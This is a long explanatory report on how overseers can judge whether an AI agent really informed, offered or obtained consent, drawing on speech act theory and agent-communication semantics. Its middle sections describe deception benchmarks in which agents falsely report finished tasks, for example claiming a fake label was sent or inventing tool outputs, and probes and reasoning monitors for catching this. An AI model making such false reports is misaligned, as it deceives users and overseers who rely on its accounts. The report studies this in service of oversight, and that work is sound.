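# How to check that an AI agent informed, offered or obtained consent, and did not merely make a tool call

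## What a communicative act is, and why a log of tool calls does not settle whether one took place

A communicative act is something a speaker does by saying or signalling something to someone, such as informing a customer of a fee, offering a refund, promising a callback or asking for consent. Philosophers usually call these speech acts, or illocutionary acts, and have studied them since the mid-twentieth century. Companies now let AI agents deal with their customers, so somebody has to judge whether an agent informed the customer, made an offer or asked for consent.

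In this report, an AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) working together with other software. The model cannot cancel a booking or send an email by itself. It writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool, such as an airline's cancellation software, and fills in the details. The surrounding system runs the request and passes the result back. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on agents that promise what they cannot deliver, describes agents as interleaving reasoning with tool calls. The model reasons a little, makes a call, takes in the result and continues.

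The log is the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The deployer is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The overseer is the person or system that must judge, either before an action goes through or afterwards, whether a communicative act took place.

An overseer can identify one kind of false report from the log alone. If a report contains "I emailed the hotel" and the log contains no email, the report is false. *Empty Commitments* cites recent work on agents that overclaim finished tasks and on agents whose reports diverge from their action logs. It adds the case of a reply that relies on something the agent has no means of doing, with no call behind it. Checking a report is harder when the log contains every call it describes.

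### An invented case

A passenger asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a $420 booking. The agent calls its send tool with this text: "Cancelling costs $90, so $330 would go back to your card, or I could do a $420 voucher. Shall I go ahead?" The tool returns "sent". The next entry in the log is the passenger's reply, "ok". The agent then calls the cancellation tool and the voucher tool, and reports to the airline: "Passenger informed of the fee, offered a voucher, and agreed."

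The airline, the passenger and the log are invented, and this example is used again later. The agent's report is consistent with the log, and every call succeeded, but it is unclear whether the agent informed the passenger, made an offer or obtained consent. The passenger may not have taken in the $90. The words about a voucher may have been an offer that binds the airline, or only a loose suggestion. The passenger's "ok" answered "Shall I go ahead?", which followed two options, $330 on a card or $420 in flights with the same airline. The passenger therefore probably agreed to cancel, but may not have agreed to take the voucher.

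The tool calls and the communicative acts differ in number. The agent used a single send call to inform, offer and ask. If the passenger agreed, that was the passenger's act, and none of the agent's tool calls corresponds to it.

### The words, the act and the effect

The vocabulary for this comes from *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin began with sentences such as "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". Somebody who says this in the right circumstances is making a bet, not reporting one. Austin then distinguished three acts. The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning, ordering or informing. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as persuading or alarming someone. For example, a speaker protests in saying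 "You can't do that", and by saying it may stop the hearer or merely annoy him.

In the invented airline case, the locution is the text about $90, $330 and $420. The illocutionary acts, if they succeeded, were informing, offering and asking permission. Whatever the passenger then felt or decided is among the effects.

A speaker can perform different acts with the same words or the same content. "It is going to charge", another of Austin's examples, can be clear in meaning and still leave open whether the speaker is warning anybody. Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, compares "Will John leave the room?" with "John, leave the room!" The two share a content, but a speaker uses the first to ask a question and the second to give an order. Saying "foul", the example in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), can make something a foul or only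 report one.

In older agent-communication languages, the sender labels each message with the act it performs, such as "inform" or "propose". Language-model agents can write plain sentences instead, which leaves the receiver to work out the act. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives the example "Find out how much item 66A costs!", which the receiver has to recognise as a request.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing the game Among Us, sorted their free-form talk into the five traditional classes of speech act. A representative presents something as true, a directive is an attempt to get the hearer to do something, and a commissive, such as a promise, commits the speaker to doing something later. An expressive, such as thanks, conveys how the speaker feels, and a declaration changes someone's official standing,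 as when a chairman appoints a treasurer. The message in the invented case contains at least three of these in two sentences. The statement about the fee is a representative, the one about the voucher looks like a commissive, and "Shall I go ahead?" is a directive because it is meant to get an answer.

In a later classification, Searle observed that many of the most important illocutionary acts, including statements and promises, are not defined by any particular effect on the hearer. An agent can therefore state a fee to a passenger who does not believe it. Austin concluded that a judge who hears the words should be able to decide which locutionary and illocutionary acts the speaker performed, though not which effects the speaker achieved. An overseer with a log has less to go on than that judge, because the judge is listening to people who can hear one another, while a log entry that reads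 "sent" does not show that anyone heard the message.

### Misfires and abuses

Saying the words is rarely enough to perform the act. Austin listed six conditions that must also be met, and sorted failures by whether the act still happens. In a misfire, it does not happen, as when someone with no authority to name a ship smashes a bottle against it and announces its name. In an abuse, the act happens but is flawed, as when someone makes a promise he does not intend to keep.

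| Austin's condition | If it fails | How it could fail in the invented airline case |
|---|---|---|
| There is an accepted procedure for doing the thing | Misfire | The airline accepts cancellations only on a signed form |
| The people and circumstances suit the procedure | Misfire | The person typing "ok" is not the ticket holder |
| Everyone carries it out correctly | Misfire | "ok" fits the refund and the voucher equally well |
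| Everyone carries it out completely | Misfire | The passenger never answers |
| The participants have the thoughts and intentions the procedure calls for | Abuse | The agent asks "Shall I go ahead?" with the cancellation already running |
| The participants behave accordingly afterwards | Abuse | The airline refuses to honour the voucher |

The difference affects what the airline owes the passenger. If the passenger's acceptance of the voucher misfired, there was no acceptance, and the airline should present the choice again. If the airline made the offer insincerely, the offer still stands and the passenger can hold the airline to it.

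Austin admitted that the six conditions overlap and that one case can often fall under several, but he did not think this mattered much in theory. It mostly doesn't matter to an overseer either, provided the line between misfire and abuse stays clear. Austin also set aside problems that can affect any action, such as duress, accident and mistake, but these do turn up in logs. A passenger who typed "ok" into the wrong chat window, for example, has had an accident that none of the six conditions quite describes.

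Searle tried to list all the conditions for making a promise. The speaker and hearer must be able to communicate normally, which means a common language, no threats and no play-acting. The speaker must be talking about his own future act. The hearer must want it done, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker must also intend to do it and intend to put himself under an obligation by saying so.

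Searle then loosened the requirement that the speaker intend to keep the promise, because insincere promises are promises too. The speaker need only take responsibility for having that intention, which is why "I promise to do it but I do not intend to" sounds absurd. Searle kept the requirement that the speaker intend to take on an obligation. He says Mr Pickwick never promised to marry the woman, because he never meant to bind himself.

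Other acts have different conditions. Giving an order requires authority over the hearer. An assertion requires some basis for supposing it true, and the speaker should believe it. A greeting requires little more than having just met the person. An overseer therefore cannot rely on a general test for whether the agent communicated.

### Uptake

Austin held that a speaker has not warned an audience unless the audience hears the words and takes them in the right sense. He called this securing uptake, which means that the hearer must recognise what act the speaker is performing. Uptake requires more than delivery, but it does not require belief or obedience. A passenger who reads "$90" and understands it as the price of cancelling has given the uptake that informing needs, even if she thinks the price is outrageous. Austin thought that a promise, too, normally needs someone to hear it and understand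 it as a promise, and he mentioned the serving of writs as a case where the law takes special precautions to secure uptake.

Two software agents can fail to check that they understand each other without either registering a fault. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes one agent writing "Schedule it for 2 PM" and another answering "Confirmed". The calls to the scheduling software go through, but the agents have wrongly assumed that they are in the same time zone. This is an illustration in a position paper, not an experimental result, but the paper makes a fair criticism that evaluators tend to measure whether the task got done and rarely whether the understanding was mutual. It argues that when an agent books the wrong flight, evaluators should ask whether it checked its interpretation before acting, since correct use of the tools does not show that it did.

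Philosophers disagree about whether every communicative act needs uptake. A bet clearly does, because it needs a taker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a dispute over refusal. Langton and Hornsby argue that when enough men take a woman's "no" to mean "yes", she can no longer refuse a sexual advance, although she can still say the word. Bird replies that refusing, like inviting or surrendering, does not depend on the audience understanding it.

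Bird's view is the safer one for an overseer to apply to refusals. A passenger who writes "no, leave it" has refused, however the agent reads it, and a rule that made refusal depend on the agent's understanding would reward agents for misunderstanding. Austin's requirement is much harder to give up for informing, because a passenger who hasn't read a message knows no more than before it was sent.

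### When a tool call counts as the act

A tool call can be a communicative act. In the log of the invented case, the agent's message to the passenger was a tool call, so we can't find communicative acts by separating talk to people from calls to software. Communicative acts also don't need words. Austin noted that a person can bet by putting a coin into a totalisator, a betting machine.

Searle explained how this is possible by distinguishing rules that regulate something people would do anyway, such as rules of etiquette, from rules that create the thing they govern, such as the rules of football. Carrying the ball over the goal line during play counts as a touchdown only because of those rules. A counts-as rule has the form "X counts as Y" and applies within some setting. For example, marking a ballot paper counts as voting in an election.

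Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* applies this idea to software, defining communicative acts by the commitments they create. A raised hand at an auction counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid, and pressing "submit" in a browser counts as authorising a credit card charge, whatever the person believed at the time.

Such a rule produces a conventional change. Austin says that once somebody with the authority has named a ship the Queen Elizabeth, calling it the Generalissimo Stalin is out of order, though the ship is physically unchanged. Sbisà argues in *How to read Austin* that this conventionality of effects plays a major role in what an illocutionary act is. Issuing the voucher in the invented case is a similar act, because it not only changes a number in a database but also makes the airline owe somebody $420 worth of travel.

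A tool call or a click can be a communicative act. The overseer has to find out which rule makes the call count as that act and what further conditions the rule contains, because the result "sent" establishes only that the call took place.

Three more invented examples show how differently the conditions can fall.

An agent emails a fee notice to an address that the passenger abandoned a year ago. The mail software accepts the message and the tool returns "sent". The wording is fine and the agent followed its procedure, but nobody received the notice, so on Austin's account the agent only attempted to inform the passenger. However, the airline's terms might count an email to the address on file as notice. In that case the airline has given notice under its terms, but the passenger still doesn't know about the fee. An overseer who records this as "informed" confuses giving notice under the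 terms with informing the passenger.

A customer scrolls past a page of conditions without reading them and presses "submit". Under the rule that Singh describes, the customer has still authorised the charge. But the click is not evidence that the customer was informed of the fee in the page's ninth paragraph. Whether the click amounts to consent to that fee is a separate question, with its own conditions.

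A developer testing the send tool emails "Your booking is cancelled and the fee is $90" to what she thinks is a dummy account. The account belongs to a real passenger, who takes the message as a notice and starts looking for another flight. There is uptake, but the developer did not mean to tell anyone anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining" and asserts nothing, even though it happens to be raining. By that reasoning, the developer did not inform anyone.

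But the accidental bidder at the auction did not mean to bid either, and on Singh's account the bid stands. The passenger could not tell the test from a real notice. Austin scorned Hippolytus for claiming that he had sworn with his tongue but not his heart, and an airline that disowned its own cancellation notice might be making much the same excuse. Labelling the messages would not settle the question, because test software can fill in the label "inform" as easily as a live system can. Davidson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, pointed out that jokers and actors would immediately borrow any sign meant to guarantee that a sentence is a real assertion.

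### The overseer's order of work

Almost any theory leads to the same answer about the dead address, but the answer about the test message depends on the theory. This dependence is the main reason for doing the work in a fixed order.

1. Choose a standard. On the mental-state standard, what the speaker believes and intends defines the act. On the public-commitment standard, the commitments that the act creates between the parties, which others can observe, define it. An overseer who puts off the choice until after reading the log will be drawn to whichever standard gives the convenient answer. With language models the choice is also harder than with people, since some philosophers deny that these systems can perform speech acts at all. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) points to Gubelmann and to Rosen and Dale on that side.

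2. Secure the record. The chosen standard determines what evidence is relevant, and "sent" is seldom enough on either. The overseer will usually want the exact text that reached the passenger and some receipt that it arrived.

3. Decide what the words did. This has to come before any checking of conditions, because an offer and a passing suggestion have different ones, and the same sentence can be either.

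4. Check the conditions of that act, one act at a time. In the invented case the agent's one-line report needs at least three separate checks. The check on "agreed" means finding out who typed "ok" and which of the two options it answered, and the log as it stands settles neither.

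## Judging the act by what the agent believed and intended

Under the mental-state standard, an airline's agent has informed a passenger of a fee only if it believed the figure and intended the passenger to believe it too. In the 1990s, researchers studying multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, defined this standard formally, but then found they could not tell whether a given program met the definitions. The question is open again for language models, because researchers now have tests that seem to detect what a model believes.

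### What "inform" means in FIPA's language

Programs from different companies can work together only if they interpret messages the same way. In the 1990s, developers had two main languages for this, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and one from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit standards body. In both, the sender labels each message with the act it performs and writes the content separately.

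In *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, Labrou and Finin define KQML's labels in terms of the agent's "cognitive" states. For instance, an agent should use "tell" only for something it believes. They don't define belief, so if an agent tells another that X, and later that X implies Y, the receiver cannot conclude from KQML's rules alone that the sender believes Y. They accepted this limitation because a full theory of belief would have described one kind of agent, and probably not every kind.

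FIPA was more ambitious. The preliminary library from FIPA (2000) contains 22 communicative acts and defines them in a logic of belief, uncertainty and intention. FIPA (2002) later gave the library the status of a standard. This is the preliminary definition of "inform":

```
⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩
   FP:  Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
   RE:  Bⱼφ
```

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invented airline case |
|---|---|---|
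| i and j | The sender and the receiver | The airline's agent and the passenger |
| φ | The content | "Cancelling costs $90" |
| Bᵢφ | i believes φ | The agent believes that cancelling costs $90 |
| Bifⱼφ | j believes φ, or believes that φ is false | The passenger has a settled view on whether the fee is $90 |
| Uifⱼφ | j leans one way or the other on φ without being sure | The passenger has a hunch about whether the fee is $90 |
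| FP | Feasibility precondition: what must be true of the sender | The agent believes the figure and doesn't think the passenger already has a view on it |
| RE | Rational effect: what the sender is trying to achieve | The passenger believes that cancelling costs $90 |

The remaining signs, ¬, ∧ and ∨, mean "not", "and" and "or". In words, the sender believes φ, does not believe that the receiver already has a view on φ, and sends the message so that the receiver will believe φ.

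The FP line combines a sincerity condition, Bᵢφ, with a condition against redundant messages. The second condition requires only that the sender not tell people what it believes they already know, so the sender does not have to find out what the receiver thinks. Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004), in *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol*, drop the redundancy condition as needless complexity, and an overseer has reason to do the same. Suppose the passenger writes "it's $90, isn't it?" and the agent replies "Cancelling costs $90." Under FIPA's definitions, the agent has performed "confirm", a separate act for receivers who are unsure, rather than "inform", but the overseer mostly wants to know whether the passenger got the right figure.

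The FP line does not require the message to arrive. FIPA does not require the rational effect either, because it lets the receiver decide whether to believe the sender. So an agent that sincerely tries to tell a passenger the fee by emailing a defunct address has met every condition in the definition, although the passenger learns nothing. Paurobally and colleagues similarly object that FIPA's conditions are about the sender and have no evident connection with the message itself. They add a separate rule for delivery, under which the receiver comes to believe that the sender sent the message. An overseer who uses FIPA's definition also needs a delivery rule, because the definition covers only the sender's side of informing.

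### Agreement as a report of an intention

FIPA treats agreeing and accepting as kinds of informing:

```
⟨i, agree(j, ⟨i, act⟩, φ)⟩            ≡  ⟨i, inform(j, Iᵢ Done(⟨i, act⟩, φ))⟩
⟨i, accept-proposal(j, ⟨j, act⟩, φ)⟩  ≡  ⟨i, inform(j, Iᵢ Done(⟨j, act⟩, φ))⟩
```

The sign ≡ means "is the same as", Iᵢ means "i intends that", and φ is now a condition attached to the deal. An agent that agrees tells the other party that it intends to act itself, while an agent that accepts a proposal tells the other party that it intends them to act. The two definitions differ formally only in who performs the action. "Propose" is also an inform, whose content is the conditional "if you come to intend that I do this, I will intend it too".

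Under these definitions, the agent in the invented case told the passenger, roughly, "if you want me to cancel, I will". By replying "ok", she told the agent that she did. This makes consent a report about her state of mind, which has some odd results.

If the passenger typed "ok" in the wrong chat window, she reported an intention she did not have, and it seems right to say that she did not consent. She also misreported her intention if she understood the question and typed "ok" while privately hoping that the cancellation would fail. In that case, though, most people would say that she consented and cannot complain when the agent cancels the flight.

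The formula also doesn't include what the airline may do. The passenger's "ok" is supposed to leave the agent with a belief about what she wants, but the agent could have formed the same belief by watching her look up cancellation terms for an hour, which nobody would call consent. Theories of consent usually treat it as changing what the other party is permitted to do, and a person can permit something without wanting it, or the reverse.

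Agreeing doesn't bind anyone either. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, pointed out that neither the original KQML nor FIPA's language had any act that commits the sender to a course of action. This helps a passenger who wants to withdraw, because she only has to use FIPA's "cancel" to tell the agent that she no longer has the intention. But an airline that had agreed to refund her could drop its intention just as easily without violating the definition of "agree".

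### Wooldridge's conformance problem

Wooldridge defined the general problem of checking as deciding whether a program, whenever it communicates in a given language, respects the conditions that the language's semantics attaches to each message. This covers every message the program might ever send, so a single log without violations cannot show that the program complies.

Checking a message's format is trivial. To check its meaning, Wooldridge treats the condition the sender must satisfy as a specification, and proving that a program meets a specification is a familiar task in computer science. If the rule for "inform φ" is that the sender believes φ, the engineer must prove that the program believes φ whenever it sends that message.

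It is hard to verify what a program believes. An engineer can prove that a variable x equals 90 whenever a certain line runs, because there is a fixed rule for reading "x = 90" off the computer's memory, but there is no such rule for FIPA's belief operator, B. Logicians interpret B with abstract mathematical models, and nobody has a systematic way of getting from a running program to the right model. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) calls this the problem of computational grounding. Two engineers could read the same source code and disagree about whether the program believes that the fee is $90, and FIPA's definitions would not settle it. FIPA conceded, in a passage the paper quotes, that showing an implementation to be correct "is not a problem which has been solved".

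Vieira, Moreira, Wooldridge and colleagues (2011) reach the same conclusion about KQML and FIPA in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*. They therefore define the acts for one agent programming language and give up on a definition that fits all programs.

*CoordX Types* (2026), a paper on shared records, notes a further obstacle: validity in FIPA's logic is undecidable because the logic contains first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Nobody can therefore build a checker that always works out whether a given formula is valid, though an engineer may still manage a proof about one particular program.

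According to *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), agent platforms such as Agent Factory, 2APL and 3APL ignore the semantics of message labels. On such a platform, the label "inform" is evidence only that some code set the label.

Others looked for a definition that, like Singh's commitments, doesn't depend on the agent's internal state. According to Wooldridge and colleagues, Pitt and Mamdani defined acts by how agents may use them within a larger protocol. An acceptance might then be a certain kind of reply to an open proposal, which an overseer can check from the order of messages in a log. However, this check will not catch an agent that answers every question about fees promptly and in the right format, but with a number it made up.

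### Knowledge in place of belief

Wooldridge kept the form of FIPA's definition but used a four-step construction to replace belief with a notion of knowledge from the theory of distributed systems.

1. An agent's local state is the point it has reached in its program together with the contents of its memory.
2. The state of the whole system is all the agents' local states taken together.
3. An agent cannot tell two system states apart if its own local state is the same in both.
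4. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every system state that it cannot tell apart from the actual one.

Agent i knows φ in state g (written Kᵢφ) if φ holds in every state g′ that looks the same to i as g (written g ~ᵢ g′). To follow the rule for informing, an agent that sends "inform φ" must know φ in this sense. Wooldridge adds that the agent need not store φ in a database or a separate variable, as long as it carries the information.

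In an invented example, an airline charges $90 to cancel a standard ticket and $60 to cancel a flexible one, and its record lists the fee for each booking. Agent A reads the record and repeats the figure. Agent B writes "$90" to everyone. A passenger with a standard ticket asks each agent for the fee.

| System state | Fee in the record | What agent A has in memory | What agent B has in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
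| g₁, the actual state | $90 | 90 | Nothing about this booking |
| g₂, a possible state | $60 | 60 | Nothing about this booking |

Both agents correctly answer "$90". Agent A can tell g₁ from g₂ because its memory differs between them. The fee is $90 in every state that looks to A like the actual one, so A knows the fee. Agent B has the same local state in g₁ and g₂, and the fee is not $90 in g₂. B therefore does not know the fee, so it broke the rule for informing even though its answer was right.

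The two messages are identical, but A looked up the fee and B did not, and an overseer can find that lookup in the log as a tool call followed by a result. This makes knowledge a much better working standard than belief, if the overseer is careful about which states are possible. If the airline charged $90 on every ticket, g₂ would not be possible and B would also know the fee. If the fee can change between A's lookup and A's message, another state is possible, in which A remembers $90 but the record already shows $60, so A no longer knows the fee. A could still knowingly write that the fee was $90 when it checked.

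The replacement has a drawback, because agents can believe falsehoods but cannot know them. Suppose the true fee is $120 and the record is wrong. On FIPA's definition, A is sincere but mistaken. On Wooldridge's, neither A nor B knows the fee, so the definition no longer separates an honest mistake from a guess. It still separates both from a lie, because an agent that has read "$120" in a reliable record and then writes "$90" knows that its statement is false. An overseer can therefore sort statements into those the agent knew to be true, those it knew to be false, and the rest, and then separate mistakes from guesses in the last group by checking whether the agent looked up the fact.

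Wooldridge tested the idea on an eight-line program. It sets a variable x to 5, skips a line that would have announced "x is not 5", commits not to announce "x is greater than 6" until x is 7, counts upwards, and then makes that announcement. Using a rule that an agent knows the values of its own variables, Wooldridge argued that the program never breaks the semantics, and called the proof "straightforward, although somewhat lengthy". The logic also contains first-order logic, so it gives no general checker either.

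In 2006 Wooldridge and colleagues automated the work for simple systems. They built a programming language, MABLE, in which each agent has an explicit list of beliefs, and used a model checker, a program that searches every possible run of a system for a violation. In one test, an agent tells another that a variable equals 10. The checker confirmed that the sender believes this whenever it sends the message. When the researchers deleted the line that gave the sender the belief but still let it send the message, this was no longer true. The method works only on systems with a finite number of states and no outside input while they run. It also needs a list of beliefs written by a programmer, which a language model doesn't have.

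Wooldridge's definition of knowledge applies to language models better than his proofs do. When a language-model agent writes a message, its local state is roughly the text in its context, including earlier messages and tool results. Under the definition, the agent knows a reliable lookup result if it is in that text. But the agent also knows a figure from 80,000 words back that played no part in what it wrote. So it is better to read this kind of knowledge as what the agent was in a position to know.

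### Honesty tests under pressure

A more direct way to test a language model's sincerity is to ask it the same question twice. The tester first asks plainly, perhaps in several wordings, and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. The tester then repeats the question in a setting that rewards a different answer, for example by giving the model the role of a salesman with a target to meet. If the model was wrong both times, it was probably ignorant. If it was right under neutral conditions and wrong under pressure, the second answer looks like a lie. Ren and colleagues used this method in MASK, a 2025 benchmark with 1,500 items. The method can mistake a change of belief for a lie, because the text that applies the pressure may also have changed the model's belief.

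*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the facts, so evaluators don't have to guess what it believes. For example, a tool might report that a file does not exist, and the test is whether the agent then claims to have downloaded it. The benchmark has 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings. The two tasks in a pair share the same facts, tools and requirements, but one adds an inducement to deceive, which can be pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to go unchecked, or a conflict between goals. All nine models tested deceived more often with the inducement, in every type of task. In long tasks with many steps, the rate of deception rose by an average of about 56 percentage points.

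Claude Fable 5, a language model, judged the cases. On a sample of 100, its judgments matched the combined verdict of human annotators 97% of the time. That is accurate enough to establish a rise of 30 points, but not to conclude much from the lowest neutral rates, some of which are below the 3% rate at which the model disagreed with the annotators.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an overseer's situation. It tests agents on everyday jobs in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify, and applies pressure through notices, altered files, failing tools or usage limits. Each of the 477 variants with pressure has a matching variant without it. A language model then compares what the agent told the user with the record of what the agent had seen and done.

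One agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and emailed it, but reported that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem. In another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

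Zhang and colleagues sort misleading reports into three types. Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Concealment is leaving out an important fact the model already knew, and equivocation is evasive wording about a problem it had already seen. To decide what the model knew, they use a rule very close to Wooldridge's, under which the output of code run at one turn can count as knowledge only from the next turn. They state explicitly that they do not judge the agent's intent.

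Of the runs the judge decided, the share it labeled deceptive ranged from none for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share for GPT-6 Astra was 1.7%, but the judge reached no decision on about 15% of that model's runs. For most models, most deceptive reports were plain falsifications.

Two of the models appear in both benchmarks, and the results are hard to reconcile.

| Model | AgentDecept, under pressure | DECEPEVAL, tool use, neutral to induced | DECEPEVAL, long tasks, neutral to induced |
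|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% | 2.2% to 36.8% | 1.5% to 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 9.3% to 36.0% | 58.3% to 83.3% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most honest model in one test, but in the other it misled people in more than half of the long tasks before anyone applied an inducement. The tests used different tasks, different judges and probably different thresholds for calling something deceptive. Whatever the explanation, an overseer should not infer that a particular message is sincere from the model's good score on one benchmark.

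### Reading the activations and the reasoning

Some researchers have tried to detect lies from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in those numbers. Given one run with a false claim and one without, their best probe would score the deceptive run higher about 98% of the time.

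The probe does worse as an alarm. When its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 57% of the 37 runs that contained falsifications. It caught 19% at a 1% false-alarm rate and all of them at 5%. A combined detector that also looked for concealment and equivocation caught 36% at the 2% setting. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate would flag about 28% of honest runs of that length. They probably cluster, which would make the true figure lower, but an airline with thousands of conversations a day would still have many honest ones to review.

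There is a more basic problem with treating this probe as evidence of belief. Gemini models wrote the deceptive reports, but Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations. The probe therefore detects how a second model processes the conversation, which is not direct evidence of Gemini's state when it wrote the report. The probe was also trained on the judge's labels, so at best it predicts the judge's verdict, which could make it useful for screening. A test of sincerity would need the speaker's own activations, which a company that rents its model from another firm usually cannot get.

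Even with the right activations, there is reason to be cautious about detectors and probes. Zhang and colleagues cite *Liars' Bench* and a follow-up study, which found that detector performance varies with the setting and the type of lie. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who criticize the idea that probes give direct access to a model's beliefs.

An overseer can also compare the reasoning a model writes before it answers with the message it sends. If the reasoning contains "the cancellation has already gone through, but I'll ask anyway" and the message is "Shall I go ahead?", that is about as good evidence of insincerity as a log can supply. The absence of such a passage is only weak evidence of sincerity. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, GLM 5.3 FlashX rejected a sponsor's instruction that conflicted with the user's wishes, then invented tool outputs and return numbers to claim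 success. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

### Do these tests revive the standard?

The new tests provide some grounds for attributing beliefs to programs, and so partly answer the old objection that nobody had a rule for doing so. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked on tool-use tasks, the judge found deception in 2.2% of cases without an inducement and 36.8% with one, although the facts and tools were the same. A model that could not understand the tool results would have done badly in both conditions. Something in the model evidently represents the fact and controls what the model reports when there is no inducement to report otherwise, which is a good part of what we mean by belief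 in people. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies that found signals inside language models associated with factual truth.

The opposing argument is that a belief should not change when only irrelevant details do. If a model answers "$90" to one wording of a question and "$60" to another, it has no single belief to compare with its message. A result from Zhang and colleagues does not establish this kind of instability, though it may seem to. They took 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had been deceptive when a notice from an authority arrived at the start, and delayed the notice by two turns. The model was then deceptive in 12 of 23 runs, down from 24 of 24. Some drop was likely anyway, because they had picked tasks on which the model deceived. A change in what a model reports also does not show that its belief changed, since a speaker with steady beliefs can lie on one occasion and not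 on another. To distinguish a changed belief from a lie, a tester would have to ask the model again under neutral conditions after the pressure and see whether it returned to its original answer.

For plain facts in the agent's recent text, such as a fee it has just looked up, it seems reasonable to speak of belief, and the overseer loses little by speaking of knowledge instead. Neither benchmark measures a model's intentions directly, yet FIPA's "inform" includes the aim that the hearer should believe the content, and "agree", "accept-proposal" and "propose" concern only intentions. The tests therefore make at most the sincerity condition for informing usable again, and their results are mostly rates over hundreds of runs, while the overseer has a single log to judge.

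### When sincerity matters to an overseer

Sincerity matters most when a statement turns out to be false. Suppose the agent told the passenger "$90" and the airline charged her $120. Her complaint is the same whatever the agent believed, but the airline needs to know what to fix. If the lookup returned 90, the record is wrong and the agent reported it correctly. If there was no lookup, the agent guessed, and the airline should make it check before it answers. If the lookup returned 120, the agent misreported the figure it received, and the airline should review its other conversations. Even then, the agent may not have lied, because language models also make copying errors. A pattern of errors across many logs, especially one that favours the airline, would be much stronger evidence of lying than one wrong figure.

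An agent's beliefs also matter when it makes a promise, even though an insincere promise is still a promise. Suppose the agent writes "I'll ring you before six" but has no way to make a call. The overseer cannot settle whether it really intended to ring, but can apply a test from Wooldridge's definition of an act called "commit", which requires the sender to know that it will do the thing before the stated condition comes true. An agent cannot know this if it has no telephone tool and nothing will start it running again before six. The overseer can check both in the list of tools and scheduled jobs, without deciding whether the model has intentions.

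The overseer can answer many other questions without considering whether the agent was sincere. Whether the passenger understood the fee depends on what reached her and how she understood it. If agent B's fixed "$90" happens to be right and she reads and understands it, she knows the correct fee, though the airline still needs to fix B's ignorance before the next passenger asks. Whether she agreed to the voucher depends on what the agent had put to her and what she meant by "ok". If the agent insincerely asked for her consent when the cancellation was already running, the log will show the cancellation call before her reply, which is enough to establish that the agent did not act on her consent.

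## Judging the act by the public commitments it creates

Under the public-commitment standard, an airline's agent has informed a passenger of a fee if its message makes someone answerable to her for the figure. The overseer checks what the parties owe each other after the message and whether they deliver it, and doesn't need to determine what the agent believed. Singh developed this standard to replace definitions such as FIPA's.

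### Singh's criteria and objections

Singh wrote about open systems, in which different companies build agents that serve different interests. He set four criteria for defining communicative acts in such a system and argued that every existing approach failed at least one.

| Criterion | What it requires | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Definitions precise enough for separate developers to build to | Descriptions in ordinary English |
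| Declarative | A statement of what must hold, not of the steps to get there | Finite-state machines, which are charts of the permitted message orders |
| Verifiable | A way to determine whether an agent is complying | Definitions based on belief and intention |
| Meaningful | A link between each message and some intuitive idea of what it does | Finite-state machines, and any other rules that only put labels in order |

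If a protocol says only that "offer" comes before "accept", a developer could rename the messages "blue" and "green" without changing how the protocol works.

Singh had two objections to mental-state definitions. The practical one, which Wooldridge also raised, is that nobody can reliably establish what a program believes. The philosophical one is that communication is public while beliefs are private, and two agents can communicate even when neither has the "right" beliefs. Honesty tests for language models are relevant only to the practical objection.

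### Three claims behind every message

Singh took the core of his definitions from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker implicitly makes three claims with each message: that it is true, that it is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in sending it. The hearer can challenge any of the three. Singh turned each claim into a commitment, written C(x, y, p), which means that x (the debtor) owes it to y (the creditor) that p holds. Here are his definitions of four acts:

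```
               True           Sincere           Justified
inform(x,y,p)  C(x, y, p)     C(x, y, xBp)      C(x, G, inform(x,y,p) ⇝ p)
request(x,y,p) C(y, x, RFp)   C(y, x, yIFp)     C(x, G, request(x,y,p) ⇝ AF C(y,x,p))
promise(x,y,p) C(x, y, RFp)   C(x, y, xIFp)     C(x, G, promise(x,y,p) ⇝ RFp)
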